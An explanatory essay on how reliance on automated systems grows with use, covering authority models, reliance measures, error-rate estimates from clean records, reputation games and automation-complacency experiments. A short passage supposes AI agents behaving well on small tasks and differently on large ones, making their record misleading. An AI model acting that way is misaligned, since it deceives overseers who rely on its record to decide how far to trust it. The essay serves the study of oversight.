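# How deference to AI systems grows with track record and long use

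## What it means to defer to a system, and how deference is measured

People and organisations make many decisions with the help of automated systems, such as credit scores, diagnostic software, risk assessments in courts and language models that write code. A system's influence over these decisions can grow or shrink over years of use without anyone changing the rules. Psychologists, economists, physicians and computer scientists have studied that change, and much of their work tries to separate the trust a system has earned from trust that has merely built up over time.

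For example, a loan officer's bank might introduce a credit score that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. In the first year, the officer reads every file and forms a view before looking at the score. The two usually agree, and when they differ, later repayments usually support the score. By the third year, the officer looks at the score first and opens the file only for applicants near the cut-off. By the fifth year, the officer no longer opens the files but still signs every loan.

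A person defers to a system when they let its output settle a decision in place of their own judgement. Deference can't be observed directly, so researchers study reliance, which is how often or how strongly people act on a system's output. High reliance may be sensible. How much is warranted depends on the evidence about the system's accuracy, the effort needed to check its output and the harm that errors would cause. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than is warranted, and under-reliance means relying on it less. The automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse". An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

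Automation bias is the habit of favouring a system's output over contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission by rejecting an applicant with a low score even though the file shows that the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. The officer makes an error of omission by approving an applicant with a high score and forged payslips because the software raised no flag.

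Complacency means checking a system less than is warranted because it has seemed reliable. A complacent loan officer can go years without making a bad loan, because complacency is defined by the checking rather than the outcome. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of where people put their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

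### The right to decide and control over the decision

A loan officer can keep the right to approve loans even when, in practice, a system's score determines who gets one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model, which concerns bosses and subordinates, shows how real authority can move away from the person who holds formal authority.

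A boss has to choose a project. She can investigate the options herself, and she learns what they are worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that climbs ever more steeply. Her subordinate investigates too and succeeds with probability *e*. If she has learned the answer she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she has not, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind pick could turn out much worse. The subordinate's favourite brings her, on average, a fraction *α* of *B*. Her expected payoff is

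*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

and she does best to go on investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *αe*)*B*. That quantity shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more closely aligned with her. If *αe* is 0.5, investigating can gain her half of *B*. At 0.95 it can gain her a twentieth. So she looks into fewer proposals and approves more of them unseen, and her formal powers stay exactly as they were.

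If the loan officer is the boss and the score is the subordinate, a good record has the same effect as a rise in *αe*. The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole worry about alignment on the grounds that subordinates have careers and interests of their own, which a score does not. For a score, *α* stands for how closely the outcome it was built to predict (default within two years, say) matches what the bank cares about.

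The same paper lists conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even while the boss keeps formal authority. Two of these are overload and urgency, and an officer with sixty applications a day faces both. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the argument to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a test of whether that approval has substance. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Many rules do not apply this test. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that, according to most of the research,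 people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that uses AI but wants its staff to keep gathering information. In the model, this aim makes the organisation more likely to leave the decision with staff and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

### Two routes to deference

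A track record, the known history of a system's successes and failures, affects deference by changing what the officer believes about the score. Incumbency, the advantage a system has from already being in use, can increase deference without changing those beliefs, because it makes departing from the system harder or riskier. Once a bank has built its forms, audits and training around a score, an officer who overrides it has extra paperwork to do and more blame to fear.

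*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how a recommendation can change a decision by changing the loss from a mistake. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Choosing the safe action when the risky one would have turned out well carries a loss of *c*₁, and choosing the risky action when it turns out badly carries a loss of *c*₂. The decision-maker should therefore take the risk whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If being wrong after taking the risk against a "safe" recommendation adds a personal penalty Δ, the threshold drops to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

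An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose refusing a good borrower counts as a loss of 1 and lending to a defaulter as a loss of 4, so that the officer should lend up to a 20% chance of default. If the officer loses a further 5, through audits and reproaches, when a borrower defaults after an overridden refusal, the threshold falls to 10%. The officer will then refuse an applicant whose chance of default they put at 15% after reading the file and seeing the score, even though that applicant should get the loan. The officer trusts the score no more than before, but the information in the file goes unused.

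Bail decisions in Kentucky are evidence that this route matters in practice. Judges there already saw a prediction of whether each defendant would fail to appear in court or face rearrest. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate predicted risk, while the calculation of risk stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the change and found that lenient decisions rose by 50%. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. The proposed explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because if a released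 defendant offends, some of the blame now falls on whoever designed it. Judges may also have read it as official guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

A loan officer may follow a score because they believe it or because overriding it is burdensome, and the two look the same in a log of decisions. After a run of unexpected defaults, an officer who believed the score should start reading files again, while one who was avoiding the burden of overriding it has much less reason to. The two reasons can also reinforce each other. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so once the officer stops challenging refusals, the score's mistaken refusals go undetected, and its lengthening record looks clean partly because those outcomes are missing.

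### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the follow rate, the share of all decisions that match the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction. The override rate is the remainder. Both are easy to calculate from any decision log, but they count a person who would have reached the same answer unaided as a follower. The switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often people who first disagreed with the system then adopted its answer.

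For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice. If a loan officer first puts the chance of default at 10%, sees a system's estimate of 20% and settles on 18%, the officer has moved eight of the ten percentage points, a weight of 0.8. The rate of checking is the share of cases in which the person opens the underlying evidence before deciding. It can fall to zero while the follow rate stays flat, as it could with the loan officer, so it is the most likely of these measures to reveal complacency early.

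None of these measures takes account of who was right. Measures that do are harder to obtain. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had first disagreed with it and the AI was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, that is the rate at which people abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Calculating it requires recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them did this. Workplaces seldom do, since the officer usually has the file and the score on the same screen. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and the reviewers note that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time.

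Suppose we know only that the follow rate is 95%. The table below shows four hypothetical loan offices, each with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. All four follow the score 950 times and override it 50 times.

| Office | Follow rate | Score right | Overrides right | Final decisions right | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 990 | 5 of 50 | 950 | 5 |
| B | 95% | 950 | 45 of 50 | 990 | 5 |
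| C | 95% | 800 | 45 of 50 | 840 | 155 |
| D | 95% | 800 | 10 of 50 | 770 | 190 |

Office B uses its score about as well as anyone could hope. Staff in Office C choose their overrides skilfully but override far too seldom, so 155 bad recommendations go through. Office D has the same poor score, but its staff choose their overrides no better than chance, so telling them to override more would make matters worse. Office A's score errs once in a hundred cases, and a tenth of its staff's overrides correct an error, which is ten times the rate expected by chance. These overrides still do harm overall because errors are so rare that the other nine in ten overturn a correct recommendation.

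The table uses the formula *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1) for final accuracy, where *a* is the share of cases the system gets right, *o* is the override rate and *q* is the share of overrides that are right. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, however accurate the system is. The follow rate determines *o* but not *a* or *q*.

Studies of real decisions have found both good and bad values of *q*. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges in its study of bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Staff on a child-welfare hotline did better when a software fault showed them some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where an override needed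 a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against reading an override as distrust. The hotline score estimated one kind of risk, and a worker could believe it entirely and still decide on other grounds, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

Scores for "appropriate" reliance can also mislead, because when most of the advice is right, people can raise their scores just by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the share of trials that participants handled correctly, by following good advice or overriding bad. This share rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input. They had followed more of the advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so someone who followed every recommendation would have scored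 75%.

### Starting tendencies, and what to ask of a case

People come to a new system already inclined for or against it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked volunteers to predict outcomes such as how well business students had done on their course, and then to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or their own (in one study, another participant's). The model forecast better in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

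The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst's volunteers became less willing to use the model after seeing its mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises later work that finds both tendencies, depending on the context, with aversion often stronger among experts in the field. The aversion result matters more for reliance over time, because it means experience with a good system can reduce reliance. But those volunteers saw a handful of forecasts in a single sitting, so the result may not apply to a loan officer who has used a system for five years.

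Three questions therefore apply to any system that people have used for a long time: how their reliance on it changed, how its reliability changed over the same period, and, where the two diverged, whether the cause was people's beliefs about the system or the burden of departing from it. A steady follow rate is not enough to answer the first two. If the applicants change and the score becomes less reliable while the officer keeps approving its recommendations at the same rate, over-reliance has grown even though the officer's behaviour has not changed.

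## How much trust a clean record justifies

Suppose the loan officer's bank also buys software that reads applicants' payslips and fills in their income. The officer compares each figure with the payslip and finds no mistakes in several hundred cases. Whether the officer can stop checking depends on how often the software is likely to err, how much an error would cost and how much checking costs.

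### From a clean record to an error rate

A clean record does not imply an error rate of zero. Software that misreads one payslip in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 of them without a mistake. To turn a record into an estimate, statisticians treat each payslip as a draw with the same unknown probability *p* of an error. An officer who begins with no idea of *p* can treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. Each clean case has probability 1 − *p*, so after *n* of them the plausibility of any given *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and large values soon drop out. The average of *p*, weighted by plausibility, is then

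1/(*n* + 2).

After 8 clean cases the expected error rate is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%.

This is the simplest case of Beta–Bernoulli updating, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark for how people revise their trust in an AI. The general version starts from an expected accuracy *a*₀ and a weight *w*, the number of cases that this starting view is worth. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected accuracy is

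(*w·a*₀ + *s*)/(*w* + *s* + *f*).

A uniform prior corresponds to *a*₀ = 0.5 and *w* = 2. The formula also gives the right response to a mistake. If the software misreads the 400th payslip after 399 clean ones, the expected error rate doubles from about 0.25% to 0.5%, and it takes another 399 clean cases to bring it back down. People revise their views less smoothly. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, 67.3% of reported beliefs about the AI did not change after feedback.

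The expected rate is an average, and the true rate could be well above it. For a more cautious figure, the officer can ask how high the error rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record over *n* cases. That rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about or achieve a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can put the share of pages with a typo below 15%, and 200 clean pages would lower that to 1.5%. The bound shrinks in inverse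 proportion to the number of cases and never reaches zero.

### When checking stops paying

A check costs *c*. It prevents a loss *L* only if the software has made an error, which has probability *p*, and the check catches it, which has probability *d*. The average saving is therefore *p·d·L*, and checking pays when

*p* > *c*/(*d* × *L*).

Suppose comparing a figure with a payslip takes $2 of the officer's time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error on a small personal loan costs the bank $1,000. The threshold is then 2/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.25%. The expected error rate falls below this after 399 clean cases, but the upper bound takes about 1,200. The table shows what happens when the bank uses the same software for larger loans.

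| Loss from an error | Threshold error rate | Clean cases until the expected rate is below it | Clean cases until the upper bound is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.25% | 399 | about 1,200 |
| $10,000 | 0.025% | 3,999 | about 12,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.0025% | 39,999 | about 120,000 |

There is disagreement about which column to use. If the bank cares only about average losses, the expected rate is the right one, because the average loss depends only on the average of *p*. An officer who cautiously waits for the upper bound carries out about 800 extra checks, at a cost of roughly $1,600. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the figures feed into further decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining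 several bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if a loan passes through ten automated steps and each has 300 clean cases behind it, the rule of three gives 1% for each step and about 10% for the chain. Yet if the same 300 loans went through all ten steps without an error, the bound for the whole chain is 1%.

However, an officer who stops at 399 cases still faces a 37% chance that the true error rate is above the threshold, and will not find out without further checks. Each check provides information as well as protection, so it makes sense to continue somewhat past 399, and further still if the bank expects to use the software for many more loans.

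The result also depends on the starting assumption. Under a uniform prior, the officer starts out expecting the software to get half the payslips wrong. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, is also meant to be neutral but puts more weight on error rates near 0 and 1. With it, the expected rate falls below 0.25% after only 200 clean cases. This kind of conflict is one reason *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever relevant evidence exists. If a pilot at another bank found 2 errors in 200 similar payslips, the officer should add those 200 cases to the count. The expected rate then falls below 0.25% only after 999 clean cases of the officer's own.

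Whichever column the bank uses, a long enough clean record makes it rational to check less. An officer who stops checking small loans after 1,200 properly verified cases is not complacent in the sense defined earlier. But the same record does not justify trust at higher stakes. Rearranging the formulas shows that, on the cautious standard, *n* clean cases justify unchecked use only where an error would cost less than *c·n*/(3*d*). In this example, each clean case adds about 83 cents to that limit. If the bank moves the software from personal loans to mortgages, where a wrong income might cost $100,000, it needs about 120,000 clean cases, a hundred times as many as it has. Even 120,000 small loans would be enough only if mortgage applicants' payslips were no harder to read, and they may be harder because mortgage applicants may be more likely to have bonuses or several employers.

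### Records that look better than they are

These calculations assume that someone verified all *n* cases. A bank often counts a case as a success because nobody complained. If the officer has processed 1,200 payslips but compared only one in ten with the original, the record contains 120 verified successes, and the upper bound is 2.5% rather than 0.25%. It also matters which 120 the officer checked. An officer who checks only applicants near the cut-off learns little about the software's errors on everyone else.

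Verification can miss errors. If the officer's own comparisons miss a fifth of them, then 1,200 comparisons that find no errors give an upper bound on the error rate of 3/(0.8 × 1,200), or about 0.31%. The officer needs 1,500 such comparisons to lower the bound to 0.25%.

People who quietly correct a system's errors can inflate its record in a more damaging way. Suppose the software misreads 15 of 1,200 payslips, and the officer notices 12 of the mistakes and types in the right figure without reporting them. The bank's file of final figures, which reflects the work of both the officer and the software, contains 3 errors, a rate of 0.25%. The software's own rate is 1.25%, five times as high. If a manager credits the file's low error rate to the software alone and abolishes the checks, the bank saves $2,400 on the next 1,200 cases but loses an extra $12,000 to errors that the officer would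 have caught.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid, or how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose a bank follows a credit score, lending to 600 of 1,000 applicants and refusing the other 400, and 18 of the borrowers default. The visible error rate is 3% of approvals. But anywhere from 0 to 400 of the refused applicants might have repaid, so the score's error rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.8% to 41.8%. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because it would also include more refusals with unknown outcomes. The bank could narrow it by lending to a small random group of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

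The formulas also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. A model can fail when conditions change, as some models of mortgage default did in the 2000s. Even a large number of cases may cover few kinds of conditions. A bank that makes 120,000 loans in a single year of rising employment has 120,000 observations of how well its software reads payslips, but only one of how its credit score performs in that kind of economy and none of how the score performs in a recession.

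New versions raise a similar problem. When a vendor updates the payslip software, the bank usually keeps the name, the contract and its trust in the product, although the program behind the clean record has been replaced. Strictly, the new version's count starts at zero, but that is too severe if the change was small. Beta–Bernoulli updating lets the bank give the old record less weight, say a tenth, so that 1,200 clean cases count as 120. The new version then needs 279 clean cases before its expected error rate falls below 0.25%. When the stakes are high, a version might never accumulate enough clean cases. A bank that verifies 500 payslips a day takes 240 working days to reach 120,000, and a vendor that releases an update every six months will have replaced the software before then.

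Finally, a record stops growing when the checking stops. If the officer stops comparing figures after 399 payslips and the software processes another 50,000, *n* is still 399, even though several years without a known mistake may make the software seem far more trustworthy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better-informed subordinate gives the boss less reason to investigate. Here, an officer who stops checking also loses the information that justified stopping, and so may not notice if the software later becomes less reliable.

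Checking a random sample avoids part of this problem. Comparing one payslip in 20 costs an average of 10 cents per case and keeps adding to the record, but it is slow to reveal a change. If the software's error rate jumps to 2%, an officer who checks every payslip will catch a first error after about 60 cases on average, while one who checks one in 20 will take about 1,250 cases, by which time the software will have made about 25 errors.

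### Advisers who wait for higher stakes

This section has so far treated errors as accidents, equally likely in every case, but a dishonest adviser can choose when to mislead. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. According to *Honestly Dishonest*, the two meet a fixed number of times, and the adviser is either a "friend", who wants what the listener wants, or an "enemy", who wants the opposite.

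An enemy who lies at the first meeting gains once and then loses all influence. Giving accurate advice for a while may work better, because the listener will then believe a lie when more depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser expects nine decisions worth $1,000 each and then one worth $100,000, and that a single exposed lie ends the relationship. An enemy has good reason to tell the truth nine times, so the records of friend and enemy are identical until the tenth decision. In Sobel's account, the same incentive can sustain a long and useful partnership without a binding contract, until the adviser gains more by exploiting the reputation than by keeping it.

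*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a related example in which a board chooses between two candidates in each of five rounds. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The more capable one is worth 1 when pursuing the policy the board wants and 0 otherwise, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this candidate shares its aims. In a single round the board would choose the safe candidate, since one-third is less than 0.5. Over five rounds there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the capable candidate at least four times. In that equilibrium, a capable candidate with opposed aims does what the board wants for the first three rounds, because keeping the position is worth more than an immediate gain. In the fourth round this candidate does so with probability one-half, and in the fifth never does.

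After three good rounds, the board in this example still puts the chance of shared aims at one-third, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way. Only good behaviour in the fourth round, when an opposed candidate might have defected, raises it to one-half. By contrast, Beta–Bernoulli updating from a uniform prior, which treats the three rounds as independent successes, would give an 80% probability of good behaviour in the next round. Past behaviour is informative only to the extent that a bad adviser would have acted differently, so tests at low stakes can reveal very little.

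Detection is harder still when honest advisers also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) models an adviser whose private information is unreliable, so the public cannot tell a lie from an honest error. An opportunist can then mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Morris (1997) shows that concern for reputation can also distort the advice of a well-intentioned adviser. A competent investment adviser may keep quiet about a promising but crazy-sounding scheme, because incompetent advisers recommend such schemes more often and the client might conclude that the adviser is incompetent too. An adviser can therefore have a clean record partly because they avoided saying anything surprising.

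A natural precaution is to start with small stakes and raise them gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that this can be the best arrangement when there may be a serious conflict of interest, although in their model the person who may have a hidden bias is the one receiving the advice. A biased party has a reason to behave well as long as larger decisions lie ahead. The more serious the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. When the possible conflict is small, the pattern can reverse. In the last round, no later decisions remain to encourage good behavior, so the biased party acts on the bias.

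A credit score has no motives, so it cannot wait for a valuable opportunity in this way, but borrowers and vendors can. In what lenders call bust-out fraud, borrowers repay small debts promptly until their credit limits rise, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. Each repayment counts in their favour when the score is calculated. A vendor might similarly offer good terms until a bank depends on its product. AI agents that carry out tasks themselves can raise the same concern without having anything like a human motive. If an agent's behaviour varies with features that distinguish small tasks from large ones, its record on the small tasks is weak evidence about the large ones, for the same reason that the board learned nothing from the first three rounds.

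### Very high reliability

Even if a system is honest and all its work is checked, testing cannot establish some levels of reliability. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* cases will all be clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one-half, so after 1,200 clean payslips there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 1,200. Littlewood and Strigini made the corresponding point about safety-critical software in 1993. Without strong prior evidence, someone who wants even odds of a given number of failure-free hours must first observe about that many.

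In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated what this means for applications such as aircraft control. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

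One proposed shortcut extrapolates from the rate at which a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But errors become rarer as the program improves, so the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

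Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But the teams may find the same parts of the problem difficult. If two versions really failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester would probably see no joint failure in 100 years, and a tester who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

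The same problem affects human checks. In the payslip example, the officer was assumed to catch 80% of errors, but a blurred scan that confuses the software may confuse the officer too. If the bank measured *d* by planting obvious mistakes, the officer may catch well below 80% of the mistakes that the software actually makes.

Testing can still be useful within these limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is most practical for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to their one-in-a-billion standard would take about 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They add that checking whether an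 answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. An officer can find the correct income on a payslip in a minute or two, but a bank may have to wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default within that time.

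## Experiments on operators who monitor reliable machines

The payslip calculations assume that an officer who ought to check will do so and will take in what the payslip shows. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators have long doubted both assumptions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites a NASA scheme for classifying aircraft incidents that already included "complacency" in the 1970s. But classifying an incident afterwards can't show that the automation caused the inattention, so researchers need experiments to test this.

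### Gauges that nobody was watching

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions.

The 1992 report gives more detail on an early version with 24 adults. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, 16 times in every ten minutes, one of four temperature and pressure gauges drifted out of range. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

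The automation's reliability was constant for one group. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of this group and 9 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between 14 and 9. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

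In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the missed faults. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group improved but did not catch up. In the 1993 experiment, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks. Participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

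In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation missed seven faults in each block did not differ significantly from people whose automation missed two, so the important factor seemed to be whether the reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Writers often cite this work as proof of a broader claim, that people pay less attention to a machine the more reliable it is. The subgroups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability itself. Even the better automation missed one fault in eight, which an airline would not consider reliable. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem at 99% reliability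 or more, but they did not test this.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Catching a fault depends partly on how often the operator looks at the gauges. If a glance is enough to spot a fault, an operator who looks every 12.5 seconds will catch 80% of the faults that last ten seconds, and one who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third. Each glance takes attention away from the joystick, and most reveal no fault. When the automation missed two faults in ten minutes, a missed fault was present for at most 20 of the 600 seconds, so the operator would see one in at most one glance in 30. If the automation missed a single ten-second fault in an eight-hour shift, the operator would see it in about one glance in 2,900.

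When failures are rare, an ambiguous sign is also less likely to indicate one. Suppose an odd reading is 20 times as likely when the automation has failed as when it is working. If the automation fails one time in eight, the reading raises the chance of a failure to 74%, and the operator should act. If it fails one time in 1,000, the same reading raises the chance to only 2%, and the operator will usually be right to ignore it. An operator who weighs the evidence perfectly will therefore miss a larger share of failures when they are rare. Doctors who screen mammograms work under similar conditions, since few scans show cancer.

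Unlike these two explanations, the usual account of complacency involves a change in the operator over time, through a feedback loop. Each time the machine is right, the operator trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the machine is nearly always right, checking less usually has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to check even less. Noticing an error would break the loop, but an operator who checks less will notice fewer errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* includes this loop in its model of how inattention develops. If the model is correct, people should check less, and follow more bad advice, the longer a machine has gone without a visible failure.

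### Trainees who see the machine fail

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this prediction with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. Engineering students could accept the diagnosis or verify it by opening the relevant readings, two to four for most faults. They had trained on the system for hours. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

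In the main test, 88 students worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had first seen 5 correct diagnoses and half had seen 20. Some in each half had also seen the aid fail once at the start.

| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Followed it, having seen no earlier failure | Followed it, having seen one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
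| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing a single failure made students much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About 20% of those who had never seen one followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Among the students with the longer sessions, those who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%.

The length of the clean record made no significant difference, and students who had seen no failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. The share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over the session either. Only their trust changed as the loop predicts. Among students who had seen no failure, ratings of the aid's trustworthiness rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply after it misled them. Those who had seen an early failure regained their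 initial trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything as it recovered.

This is weak evidence against the loop. With 22 students in each cell, the experiment could not have detected a modest effect of experience. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that it also compressed into two hours a process that is supposed to take months or years. A student who has been told to check, and who knows that a researcher is recording every click, may find it easier to keep checking for an afternoon than a technician would on a routine day in the third year of the job.

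An earlier study from the same laboratory had also found a benefit from seeing failures. Manzey and colleagues describe this 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced a failure were more likely to accept the aid's advice without checking it properly. But the benefit seems to be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became better at watching for faults the aid had not reported, but they were no better at checking the diagnoses it did give and no less likely to follow a wrong one. A bank that trained its officers by showing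 them misread payslips could not assume they would also become more careful about the credit score.

### Looking without seeing

In an earlier Berlin experiment reported in the same 2012 paper, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of 14 students who had no aid got it right.

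Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and those readings unambiguously contradicted its diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while students who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the 88-student experiment, only one knew that the readings contradicted it. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much lower.

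These numbers are small, but they affect how far anyone can trust a measure of checking. If a bank requires a loan officer to open every file, the measured rate of checking will stay at 100% even after the officer stops reading them.

### How much checking would be enough

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Someone watching several instruments must divide their attention, and even the best division leaves gaps in which a brief fault can come and go. Missing a fault is therefore not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal observer would look and then show that people look less often.

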